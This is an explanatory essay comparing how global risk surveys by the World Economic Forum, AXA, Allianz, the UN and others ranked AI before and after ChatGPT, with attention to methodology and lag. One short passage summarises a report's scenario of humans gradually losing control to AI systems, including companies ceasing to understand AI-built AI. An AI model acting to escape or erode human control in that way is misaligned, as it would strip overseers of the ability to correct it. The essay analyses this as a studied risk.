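# How Periodic Global Risk Assessments Reranked Artificial Intelligence After Late 2022

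## What periodic risk assessments are and how their editions can be compared

A periodic risk assessment is a document that an institution issues at more or less regular intervals, setting out the dangers that it or the people it consults consider gravest. Publishers include insurers, governments, foundations, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that runs the annual meeting in Davos. Each dated issue is an edition, and readers can compare two editions to see which risks have risen or fallen in the ranking. Newspapers usually report the assessments this way.

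The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines a global risk as any event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources, and its list includes inflation. Academic researchers tend to use narrower terms. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that threatens the death of a significant fraction of humanity or a worldwide loss of well-being, and an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or something of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse. A risk can therefore stand near the top of the Forum's ranking without anyone on the panel believing that it could end civilisation.

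These documents serve different purposes. The UK Government writes its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public services. The US Director of National Intelligence presents a threat assessment to Congress each year because the law requires it (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Insurers use theirs to argue for prevention and, presumably, to sell insurance. In its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) justified collecting opinions by arguing that perceptions decide which policies win support, whatever technical studies find. That seems right, so a survey can help predict what governments and companies will do next even if the opinions it records are mistaken.

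### Three kinds of assessment

Most of the well-known series are risk perception surveys. The publisher sends a fixed list of risks to selected respondents and ranks the risks by their answers, but ranking methods differ. The World Economic Forum asks each respondent which of 33 risks is most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year, and counts the votes. It then asks respondents to rate the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, separately over two years and ten years, and averages the ratings. Allianz (2026), the German insurer, lets respondents to its Risk Barometer name up to three risks and publishes the percentage who chose each. In the survey for AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), which the polling company Ipsos runs for the French insurer, respondents rank 20 risks by their potential impact on society. The United Nations combines perceived likelihood and perceived severity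 into a single score called importance. First place therefore means the most votes in one series and the highest average rating in another.

These surveys don't measure how often anything happens or how much damage it does, and their respondents aren't a random sample. The Forum surveys its own network of academics, executives and officials, while Allianz surveys customers, brokers and some of its own staff. Fewer people also answer the later questions. The Forum received 1,564 responses to its latest survey and kept 1,302 after filtering, and 1,105 of those people rated the severity of at least one risk.

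Other assessments record the judgement of a panel or a group of invited authors. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, covers five dangers, each with a two-page overview and an article by a specialist. It gives no scores, so readers can compare editions only by the topics the foundation chose and what the authors wrote about them. The Doomsday Clock instead gives a single figure, the time to midnight, which represents how close the world is to catastrophe. The Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The figure cannot be divided among its causes, so readers can learn how much any one danger moved the hand only from the accompanying written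 statement.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly review of the science, is also a panel report. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

Governments also keep risk registers, in which officials score scenarios rather than count opinions. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the UK Government does this. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent, and score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) based on seven dimensions of harm, from human welfare to international order. Outside experts challenge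 the results. The 2026 edition holds 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials built the method for sudden events, so the government assesses 26 slow-moving problems, such as climate change, separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*.

The American threat assessment fits none of these descriptions neatly. It is a government document, but the intelligence agencies write it as a joint judgement, so it is closer to a panel report than to a register. Two further series cover only AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, and received 2,778 responses in 2023, a response rate of 15 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a panel of scientists, industry leaders and others who make predictions about AI every month. Both series collect forecasts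 about AI alone, so neither can show how AI ranks against war or disease.

| Series | Kind | Respondents or authors | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, Global Risks Report | Opinion survey | About 1,300 experts and leaders | Yearly |
| AXA, Future Risks Report | Opinion survey | 4,345 experts; 24,000 members of the public | Yearly |
| Allianz, Risk Barometer | Opinion survey | 3,338 risk specialists | Yearly |
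| United Nations, Global Risk Report | Opinion survey | 1,300 people in 155 countries | 2024 and 2026 editions |
| Global Challenges Foundation, Global Catastrophic Risks | Invited authors | Scientists and policy specialists | Roughly yearly |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Doomsday Clock | Panel | Science and Security Board | Yearly |
| UK Government, National Risk Register | Scored register | Officials, with outside experts | Irregular; 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions |
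| US Annual Threat Assessment | Joint agency judgement | Intelligence agencies | Yearly |
| AI Impacts, Expert Survey on Progress in AI | Forecasting survey | AI researchers | Irregular; 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Forecasting survey | AI experts and superforecasters | Monthly |
| Bengio and colleagues, International AI Safety Report | Panel | Over 100 experts | Yearly, with updates between |

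### Why a rank can move when opinions have not

A risk's score is the rating or share of votes that respondents gave it. Its rank is its position when all the scores are sorted, so it also depends on the other risks' scores. Here is an invented survey of four risks, with severity rated from 1 to 7.

| Risk (invented figures) | First edition: score | First edition: rank | Second edition: score | Second edition: rank |
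|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 5.0 | 1 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 4.8 | 2 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Epidemic | 4.6 | 3 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Debt crisis | 4.5 | 4 | 5.3 | 1 |

Respondents to the second edition rate drought as more severe than before, but it falls from first place to third, so a headline saying that fears of drought had eased would be false. In a milder case, changes in legislation and regulation stayed in fourth place in the 2026 Risk Barometer although a larger share of respondents chose them. Allianz reports movement by position, not percentage, so it recorded no change.

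The score gap between neighbouring ranks also varies along the list. In the first United Nations ranking, natural hazards came fourth with an importance score of 35.0 and natural resource shortages came eighth with 34.3, a difference of 0.7 points across four places. The last two risks were 2.9 points apart, so the last one (an event in space) could have gained two points without moving up. Rankings also depend on the question respondents were asked. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) led with large-scale war rising 16 places in the second UN edition, but that ranking was by imminence, meaning how soon respondents expected a risk to materialise. Climate change inaction still came first by importance.

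A risk's rank can also change when nobody changes their mind. Suppose, in another invented survey, that 1,000 people each vote for one risk, and that 240 choose "technology failure" and 200 choose "drought". The next year, the publisher replaces "technology failure" with two entries, and the same 240 people split between them, with 130 choosing "cyberattack" and 110 choosing "network breakdown". Drought now leads with the same 200 votes. Merging two entries has the opposite effect.

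The lists of risks change between editions. The World Economic Forum renamed "Cyber espionage and warfare" as "Cyber insecurity" for its latest survey, arguing that the underlying concept had stayed broadly the same. That may be right, but the new name is plainly broader, and respondents worried about ordinary criminals could now choose it more readily. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) covered 25 risks; the 2026 edition has 20, one of them new. The new risk, social fragmentation, entered the experts' top ten, so every risk below it ranked one place lower than it otherwise would have. Because the list is shorter, tenth place in the 2026 edition is also a slightly weaker result than tenth place in the 2025 edition.

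The panel can also change between editions, which can alter the ranking. In the first UN survey, only respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean put a global financial crisis among their top concerns, so recruiting more people there would raise it in the world ranking. Within AXA's 2026 edition, the general public placed climate change first, while the experts placed it second. For the 2023 edition of the researchers' survey, the organisers invited authors from six publication venues, up from two the year before, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

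Time horizons are the easiest of these changes to overlook. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) ranks extreme weather fourth over the next two years and first over the next ten, based on the same respondents in the same survey. When risks are given as probabilities, the size of the effect can be calculated. British officials judge malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster. If an attack has a 3 per cent chance of happening within two years and the danger stays constant, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.97^2.5, or about 7.3 per cent. The longer horizon alone would move the attack from the register's third likelihood band (1 to 5 per cent) to its fourth (5 to 25 per cent). Wording can also add a horizon to a question that had none. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some participants a version of its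 question on human extinction with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

Some movements between editions are genuine reassessments rather than artefacts. In 2026 the UK Government raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5 because further analysis had pointed to much worse effects on essential services, although the pipes were no more fragile than before.

### Institutional lag

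Even a perfectly consistent series lags behind events. Institutional lag is the time between a change in the world and the first edition that reflects it, and it has three parts. The publisher first has to wait for the next round of fieldwork, the weeks in which respondents answer. Staff then need time to process the answers and publish. If the risk list has no suitable entry, respondents also cannot register the change until someone revises the list.

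Suppose an annual survey collects answers every September and publishes them on 15 January. If a new kind of hazard appears on 1 November 2031, the answers published in January 2032 will predate it.

| Date (invented) | What happens | Months since the hazard appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2032 | An edition comes out, using answers from September 2031 | 2.5 (no effect) |
| 1 September 2032 | Next fieldwork opens | 10 |
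| 15 January 2033 | First edition that can reflect the hazard, if the list has an entry for it | 14.5 |
| 15 January 2034 | First edition that can reflect it, if staff add the entry a year late | 26.5 |

How soon an edition can cover a hazard depends a good deal on when the hazard happens to appear. If the hazard had appeared on 31 August 2031, the January 2032 edition could have covered it after four and a half months.

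Publishers release risk assessments some time after gathering the evidence for them. The World Economic Forum finished its latest fieldwork on 22 September 2025 and published the results on 14 January 2026. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* notes that the UK's 2023 register rested on an internal assessment from 2022. Officials have since begun reassessing risks more regularly, starting with the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The year in a title doesn't reliably show when an assessment was made or published, and the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 edition, for example, came out on 15 December 2025.

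Revising the list of risks can take the longest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created its Clock in 1947 and first weighed climate change in 2007. The 2026 British register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Broad entries shorten the delay because respondents can fit a new worry under an existing heading, but readers then can't tell which worry they had in mind. The Forum also invites respondents to nominate risks missing from its list, but it does not rank these nominations.

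### Late 2022 and the events after it

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The release is a convenient dividing line because its date is exact and because it introduced a capable AI system to people who had never used one, including the executives and officials who fill in risk surveys. When comparing editions, the date a survey was conducted matters more than the date its results were published. An edition published in January 2023 cannot be a response to ChatGPT if its answers were collected the previous September, even though it came out after the release.

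These are the events against which later editions can be placed:

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.
- **November 2023.** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and announce an international scientific report on the subject. The first edition follows on 29 January 2025, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).
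- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early example of a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.
- **October 2025.** The chair of the international report, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, issues an extra update because AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) update describes systems that reason step by step and work on their own for longer.
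- **3 February 2026.** The second full edition appears, a date that PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives. Its authors find that AI agents, systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, have become more capable and reliable over the past year, though still prone to basic errors.

Nearly all of the 2026 editions are based on answers collected before autumn 2026, so the yearly surveys cannot reflect that autumn's events until 2027.

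## The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum has published its Global Risks Report since 2006, when terrorism and bird flu were among the leading worries. The rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, which the Forum runs in late summer or autumn. In the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the same respondents, in one questionnaire, ranked the harms of AI 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten.

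### Who answers, and what the Forum asks

The latest rankings are based on responses from 1,302 people. Of these, 38 per cent work in business, 24 per cent in academia, 13 per cent in civil society groups, and 10 per cent each in governments and international organisations. More than half live in Europe or North America, and about 6 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The Forum gives every respondent equal weight, so the global ranking leans towards the views of European and North American executives and academics.

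The mix of respondents changes between editions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) drew on a survey of 909 people, 17 per cent of whom worked in government. Changes in the mix could affect AI's ranking because the groups disagree about it. In 2025, respondents from business, government, civil society and international organisations all ranked AI among the top ten risks for the coming decade, but academics did not. Academics then grew from 19 to 24 per cent of respondents, and AI still rose one place.

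The severity question reads "Please estimate the likely impact (severity) of the following risks". Severity is meant to cover effects on people, the economy and environmental resources worldwide. The Forum doesn't explain how respondents should treat probability. Someone who sees a small chance that AI will end civilisation and someone who is sure it will put a few million people out of work might both answer 5 out of 7. In the 2020 and 2021 surveys, the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately, so those two opinions would have produced different answers.

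For the question about the current year, respondents to the 2024 edition could pick up to five risks from a special list of 20. Since 2025 they have picked one risk from the main list of 33, so only the 2025 and 2026 results are comparable with each other.

### 2020 to 2023: AI shares an entry

From 2020 to 2023, the Forum's list of risks had no separate entry for AI. The 2020 edition listed "adverse consequences of technological advances", with AI, geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate) and synthetic biology (the redesign of living things) as examples. In the survey, which more than 750 people answered in autumn 2019, this entry ranked outside the top ten for both likelihood and impact. The report's chapter on digital technology covered AI alongside 5G networks and quantum computing, and its main criticism was that countries had no common rules for any of them.

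More than 650 people answered the survey for the 2021 report in autumn 2020, and technological advances again missed the top ten for likelihood and for impact. But the Forum also asked when each risk would become a critical threat to the world, and about half of the respondents answered five to ten years for technological advances. Only weapons of mass destruction, state collapse and biodiversity loss had higher shares. So two years before ChatGPT was released, many respondents already expected trouble from new technology in the second half of the 2020s.

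Nearly 1,000 people answered the survey for the 2022 edition in autumn 2021. Technological advances ranked 8th among the threats five to ten years away, but no technological risk reached the top ten for severity over the decade. The Global Risks Report 2022 called this a possible blind spot. Respondents also thought international efforts to manage AI were among the least advanced of those the Forum asked about.

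The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) came out on 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release. According to its technical notes, the survey ran from 7 September to 5 October 2022, ending eight weeks before the release.

For that edition the Forum introduced the three time frames that it still uses: the current year, two years and ten years. It now grouped AI with quantum computing, biotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". The more than 1,200 respondents ranked this entry outside the top ten on both the two-year and the ten-year lists. Their main worries for 2023 were energy, the cost of living, inflation, food supplies and cyberattacks on infrastructure. The Global Risks Report 2023 predicted that AI research would continue quickly, and it discussed AI largely in connection with privacy and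 new weapons.

### 2024 to 2026: AI has its own entry

The World Economic Forum's first risk survey after ChatGPT's release ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023. The Forum had just revised its list to 34 risks, seven of them new, and given AI its own entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". It defines this as intended or unintended harm to "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies" from advances in AI, including generative AI. The definition is broad enough to cover both a biased hiring program and an accidental war, but it doesn't mention human extinction.

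The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranked AI 29th among risks over the next two years and 6th over the next ten. AI ranked 31st and 6th in the 2025 edition, and 30th and 5th in the 2026 edition. Nearly 1,500 experts answered the survey for the 2024 edition, according to Zurich's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), a summary by the insurance company that helped produce the report.

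| Edition | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Entry that covers AI | Place of that entry | Misinformation, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Autumn 2019 | Over 750 | Likelihood and impact over ten years | Adverse consequences of technological advances | Outside both top tens | No entry |
| 2021 | Autumn 2020 | Over 650 | As in 2020; also, when will the risk become a critical threat? | Adverse outcomes of technological advances | Outside the top tens for likelihood and impact; 4th among threats five to ten years away | No entry |
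| 2022 | Autumn 2021 | Nearly 1,000 | Severity over ten years; also, when will the risk become a critical threat? | Adverse outcomes of technological advances | Outside the top ten for severity; 8th among threats five to ten years away | No entry |
| 2023 | 7 September to 5 October 2022 | Over 1,200 | "Likely impact (severity)" over two and ten years, from 1 to 7 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Outside both top tens | Outside the top ten |
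| 2024 | 4 September to 9 October 2023 | Nearly 1,500 | As in 2023 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Two years: 29th of 34. Ten years: 6th | 1st |
| 2025 | 2 September to 18 October 2024 | 909 | As in 2023; also, which one risk is most likely to cause a global crisis this year? | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | This year: 13th. Two years: 31st of 33. Ten years: 6th | 1st |
| 2026 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | 1,302 | As in 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | This year: 8th. Two years: 30th of 33. Ten years: 5th | 2nd |

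Nearly all of AI's rise on the severity lists happened between the 2023 and 2024 editions. The Forum gave AI its own entry in the same year that ChatGPT spread, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The new entry could have raised AI's rank even if nobody had changed their mind, because AI no longer shared a rating with geoengineering and brain implants. On the 2024 ten-year list, AI ranked 6th and the entry for those remaining technologies ranked 24th.

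The new entry can't be the whole explanation, though. Misinformation and disinformation had been on the list under the same name since the 2023 edition, and within a year it rose from outside the top ten on both the two-year and ten-year lists to 1st and 5th. Something had changed respondents' minds about false information, and software that could write it on request is an obvious candidate. The many elections due in 2024 may well have influenced them too. The same respondents had probably also changed their minds about AI.

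AI's other advance is on the current-year list, where it rose from 13th in 2025 to 8th in 2026 with 4 per cent of the votes, or about fifty of the 1,302 respondents. The 9th and 10th risks had 3 per cent each and the 11th had 2 per cent, so a couple of dozen different votes would have put AI back outside the top ten. The small movements on the two-year list mean even less, as AI had five risks below it in 2024, two in 2025 and three in 2026.

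### Why AI is low over two years and high over ten

In the 2026 edition, respondents gave AI an average severity score of 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. About half rated it 6 or 7 over ten years, and about one in ten did so over two.

Part of this gap is not specific to AI, because respondents expect nearly every risk to get worse. In 2024, 33 of the 34 risks scored higher over ten years than over two, and in 2025 all 33 did. In 2026, the only exception was geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rival countries. A risk ranks higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list only if its score rises by more than those of some risks above it. In 2026, AI's ten-year score was 1.78 points higher than its two-year score, which lifted it 25 places, the largest climb of any risk. Biodiversity loss gained more points but climbed only 24 places,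 from 26th to 2nd.

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank over the two-year horizon. Respondents may see AI's harms as still fairly distant, or they may count them under more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

Respondents may register some of their worries about AI under other entries. The entry for lack of economic opportunity explicitly includes workers displaced by automation, so a respondent who fears that AI will take people's jobs can register the fear there. Cyber insecurity and armed conflict could absorb other worries. But respondents rate the same overlapping entries for the next ten years, and over that period AI ranks 5th. Overlap could explain the gap between the near-term and ten-year rankings only if the near-term harms of AI mostly have entries of their own and the long-term ones mostly don't. This may be partly true,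 since the list has an entry for false information but none for humans losing control of machines.

Distance in time is the simpler explanation, and another result in the 2026 survey supports it. The Forum asked for the first time about the outlook for each category of risk. For technology, 32 per cent of respondents expected the next two years to be calm or stable, and 18 per cent expected the same of the next decade. Even 18 per cent was unusually high compared with the other categories, so these respondents don't seem to be pessimistic about technology in general.

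The same panel ranked AI 8th among the likely crises of 2026 but 30th for severity over the two years beginning in 2026. The rankings can differ this much because the first counts votes and the second averages scores, so a small, very worried minority can give a risk a high rank in the first while barely changing the second. Suppose that 4 per cent of respondents rate AI at 7 for two-year severity and everyone else rates it at about 3.35. The average is then 3.5, the score AI received. If the same 4 per cent all name AI as the coming year's crisis, it ranks 8th, because most other risks get hardly any votes.

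Business executives seem to see AI as a nearer threat than the main panel does. In the Forum's separate Executive Opinion Survey, conducted between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries, in the top five in 20, and 4th in South-Eastern Asia. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the main panel rated risks to the whole world. Still, the executives' answers make it harder to believe that the main panel ranked AI 30th because decision-makers everywhere regard its harms as a problem for the 2030s.

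### The charge of complacency

Although respondents moved AI down from 29th to 31st in the Global Risks Report 2025, the report warned against complacency because the field was moving fast and its products were becoming widespread. It noted that companies and individuals had spent the year experimenting with AI tools. The warning appears under a heading that describes technological risks as still "under the radar". The Forum's glossary uses that term for a risk when new information, a marked deterioration or an approaching decision suggests that its severity is rising or is already higher than people perceive.

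This argument is incomplete. Speed and ubiquity are reasons to expect surprises, but not necessarily severe ones. Showing that respondents were complacent would require naming a harm that was likely within two years and that they had overlooked. The harms that edition discussed were false content, biased algorithms, surveillance and the misuse of biotechnology. Respondents had hardly overlooked false content, which they ranked 1st, and they ranked censorship and surveillance 16th. Someone who had already rated those risks highly could reasonably have had little additional concern about AI.

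Elsewhere, the same edition contains better evidence for the charge. In autumn 2022, more than six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, respondents did not place armed conflict among their leading risks for the next two years. In autumn 2024, armed conflict ranked first, with 23 per cent of respondents choosing it as the most likely crisis of 2025. The panel can evidently underrate an obvious danger over a two-year horizon. The authors don't connect that miss with AI, although it would have supported their argument.

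The Forum didn't follow its own advice very far either. The 2025 edition has in-depth sections on six themes, including trade, pollution and ageing societies, but none on AI. Those sections discuss AI as a cause of political polarisation and as something that speeds up biotechnology. The 2026 edition has a long section on AI, and it explains the low rank instead of contesting it.

### Misinformation as a stand-in for AI risk

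If respondents did record their near-term worries about AI under another risk, it was most likely misinformation. Misinformation ranked 1st on the two-year list in 2024 and 2025, and it fell to 2nd in 2026 only because geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to 1st. These rankings might suggest that AI has led the Forum's near-term list all along, counted as misinformation.

The strongest evidence for this comes from the current-year question in the 2024 edition, which included "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" in its list of 20 risks. It ranked 2nd, behind extreme weather, and 53 per cent of respondents chose it as one of their five. This shows concern at least in autumn 2023, when the Forum named AI and false information together. In the same edition, respondents also listed misinformation among their main concerns about AI, along with job losses, criminal use, discrimination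 and weapons.

In its 2025 report, the World Economic Forum argued that generative AI lowers the cost of producing and distributing false content and makes that content harder to tell apart from human work. State agencies, activists and criminals can automate their campaigns, and AI systems also introduce errors when they invent facts.

But the top entry on the two-year list doesn't mention AI. The Forum defines misinformation and disinformation as persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely through media networks and turns public opinion towards distrust of facts and authority. Propaganda and rumour fitted that definition long before chatbots existed. The Forum also gave several reasons for concern that have little to do with AI, including a year crowded with elections, fragmented media and low trust in the news. In a sample of 47 countries, only 40 per cent of people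 said they trusted most news.

People who answer these surveys can also tell AI and misinformation apart. On the ten-year list, they ranked misinformation 4th and AI 5th in 2026. In the Executive Opinion Survey of 2024, business leaders in Azerbaijan ranked AI first and misinformation third among threats to their country, and those in Canada ranked the two equal fifth. If they had regarded AI and misinformation as the same thing, they would have had little reason to use two of their five choices on it.

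Directly testing whether misinformation stands in for AI in the two-year ranking would require individual answers, but the Forum's rankings show only averages. The theory would gain support if the respondents who gave misinformation a 7 over two years tended to be the ones who worried about AI over ten. The available evidence suggests that the misinformation category covers one near-term harm of AI, the mass production of convincing falsehoods, along with much that isn't AI. It doesn't cover lost jobs, autonomous weapons or loss of control, so its first place in 2024 and 2025 doesn't amount to a first place for AI.

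The neighbouring entries are a poor guide too, because the Forum keeps changing what they cover. Cybercrime moved from the cyber entry to an economic entry about crime in 2025, then moved back with the renaming in 2026. "Technological power concentration" was a separate risk in 2024, and respondents named it as one of only two drivers of harm from AI. In 2025 the Forum merged it into a wider economic entry that also covers minerals. After that, respondents worried about a few companies controlling AI had a much less obvious place to record that concern.

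### From "AI in charge" to "AI at large"

The Global Risks Report has kept the same wording for its AI entry since 2024, but its account of the danger has changed. The 2024 chapter, "AI in charge", is mostly about ownership. A few companies and countries control the supply chain for advanced AI, and governments that see the technology as a matter of national security are reluctant to restrain it. If banks and public services all rely on the same few models, or on one cloud provider, a single weakness can spread through all of them. Regulation may make matters worse, since licensing that improves oversight could also protect dominant companies. Countries without their own AI fall further behind because those that have it can use it to make the next breakthrough.

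The rest of the 2024 chapter concerns war. An AI system might misread a fighter jet flying close to a border, which a human officer would recognise as posturing, and start a conflict. The Global Risks Report 2024 describes nuclear weapons as the gravest case, with consequences that could be existential. If one country suspects that a rival's AI could find and destroy its missiles before it can strike back, deterrence weakens.

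The 2026 section, "AI at large", shifts the focus to workers and ordinary citizens. It begins with unemployment, giving two very different estimates and endorsing neither. One is that employers worldwide will create 170 million jobs and displace 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. The other is that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. In the section's worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together, the owners of capital take most of the gains, and heavily indebted governments have little money to respond.

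The Global Risks Report also considers what happens to people who no longer have work. It says that even a generous basic income might leave many of them without a sense of purpose, and cites research linking unemployment to depression and anxiety even in countries with welfare states. It keeps the passage on war and adds that a crisis that once took days to escalate could do so in seconds. It no longer assumes that keeping a human in the loop solves the problem, since people under pressure may defer to a machine or believe a fabricated order.

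The Global Risks Report 2026 also gives loss of control more prominence than the 2024 edition did. The 2024 report mentioned self-improving models with growing power over the physical world, and some respondents raised the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any task a human can. The 2026 report calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies. It describes a slow route, in which people hand over one function after another until they have little influence left over the economy or government, and says this could happen without a sudden leap in ability. It also suggests that companies using AI to develop AI may stop understanding their own systems. A permanent loss of control would count as an existential risk, but the discussion takes up a few paragraphs in a section mainly about jobs, meaning and war.

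We can't learn from these chapters what respondents had in mind when they rated AI. For the 2026 edition, the Forum gathered the views of 161 colleagues and outside experts in interviews and workshops between May and November 2025, but the survey closed on 22 September. The text therefore covers two more months of events than the rankings and reflects the views of a different group.

### Whether the survey measures risk or elite mood

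A sceptic could say that these rankings only reflect what the survey's well-connected respondents have been reading in the newspapers. The two-year list offers some support. Inflation was 7th in 2024, 29th in 2025 and 21st in 2026. Economic downturn went from 9th to 19th to 11th over the same years. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from 14th to 9th and then, after a year of arguments over tariffs, to 1st. Some of these swings follow real events, such as the fall in inflation by 2025, but global risks over a two-year horizon probably don't change that quickly.

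The Forum would not dispute much of this. In the preface to the 2026 edition, its managing director, Saadia Zahidi, writes that the report offers no predictions and sets out a range of possible futures to focus leaders on emerging challenges "with a view to prevention and management". According to the glossary entry for under-the-radar risks, a danger can also be worse than the survey suggests. On this account, elite opinion is itself worth measuring, and the United Nations makes a similar argument for its own survey.

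That answer is fair as far as the purpose goes, but less convincing as a defence of how the Forum presents the results. The main chart is titled "Global risks ranked by severity", so a busy reader will naturally take the top risks to be the most severe. "Perceived severity" would have been more accurate. The Forum also does not choose its respondents for their knowledge of AI, so their ratings are good evidence of how seriously senior people take AI but weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

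The mood explanation also fits AI less well than it fits inflation or trade. AI stayed in the bottom five or six of the two-year list in 2023, 2024 and 2025, although it was rarely out of the news. If respondents were repeating the headlines, AI should have risen sharply in at least one of those years. It has also hardly moved on the ten-year list, which extreme weather has led in all three editions.

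Three editions are a short run, however, and the Forum's respondents have changed their minds about technology before. In a 2025 review of 20 editions, the World Economic Forum found that views of long-term technological risks had been among the most volatile in the survey. The technological risks on its 2006 list included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing" (the spread of small computers into everyday objects), none of which has an entry today.

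## The AXA and Allianz surveys of insurance and business experts

Two European insurers, AXA and Allianz, also publish yearly risk surveys. In 2026, AXA's experts ranked AI 1st among the risks of the next five to ten years, and Allianz's respondents ranked it 2nd among the risks facing businesses in the coming year. The World Economic Forum's panel ranked AI 5th over ten years, which is close to AXA's result, but 30th over two years, far below Allianz's. The results differ partly because the surveys asked different people different questions, and Allianz's new name for its AI entry may also have contributed.

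### AXA's two panels and its points

AXA has published its survey for 13 years. It gives an online questionnaire to two groups, which it calls experts and the general population. The 2025 edition surveyed 3,595 experts in 57 countries, with nearly half in Europe and only 128 in Africa. Of these experts, 82 per cent worked for AXA, mainly in risk management, and the rest came from its professional networks, mostly in financial services. AXA counts all staff who answer as experts, whatever their specialism, so an expert in this survey may know little about AI.

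For the second group in 2025, Ipsos surveyed 23,000 adults in 18 countries, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and occupation. The American sample was the largest, at 5,000 people, followed by the German one at 2,000. Every other country, whether as small as Ireland or as large as China, had 1,000.

Respondents to the 2025 edition chose, from a list of 25 risks, the five with the greatest potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first choice earned a risk five points, a second choice four, and so on down to one, so the most widely chosen risk doesn't always rank first. If 600 of 1,000 experts placed AI third and 500 placed climate change first, climate change would get 2,500 points and AI 1,800, even though more experts chose AI.

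Fieldwork for that edition ran from 14 May to 19 June 2025. AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in October, draws on responses from 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. If AXA kept to the same calendar, respondents answered in the spring, before the public alarm about AI in September 2026.

### AI in AXA's rankings

| Edition | Rank of "AI and big data" among experts | Rank among the general public |
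|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | In the top ten in one of the two years | – |
| 2022 | 14th | 19th |
| 2023 | 4th | 11th |
| 2024 | 4th | 10th |
| 2025 | 4th of 25 | 7th |
| 2026 | 1st of 20 | 2nd |

The experts ranked AI ten places higher in 2023 than in 2022. If those surveys ran at the same time of year as the 2025 one, the 2022 experts answered some months before ChatGPT's release and the 2023 experts about half a year after it. Some of the rise was a recovery, because AI had already been in the experts' top ten in 2020 or 2021 before dropping out. The entry also covers big data, so a respondent could have chosen it in any of these years out of concern about companies hoarding personal information, without thinking about chatbots.

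The public was slower than the experts to move AI up its ranking. AI rose in every edition from 2023 to 2026, but in 2025 the public still ranked it lower than the experts did. Some of the smaller rises may partly reflect changes in which countries were surveyed. For 2025, Ipsos added Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and Türkiye and dropped Australia, and AXA warns readers to take this into account. Brazil was one of the three countries most worried about AI that year, but one country in 18 can't have had much effect on its own.

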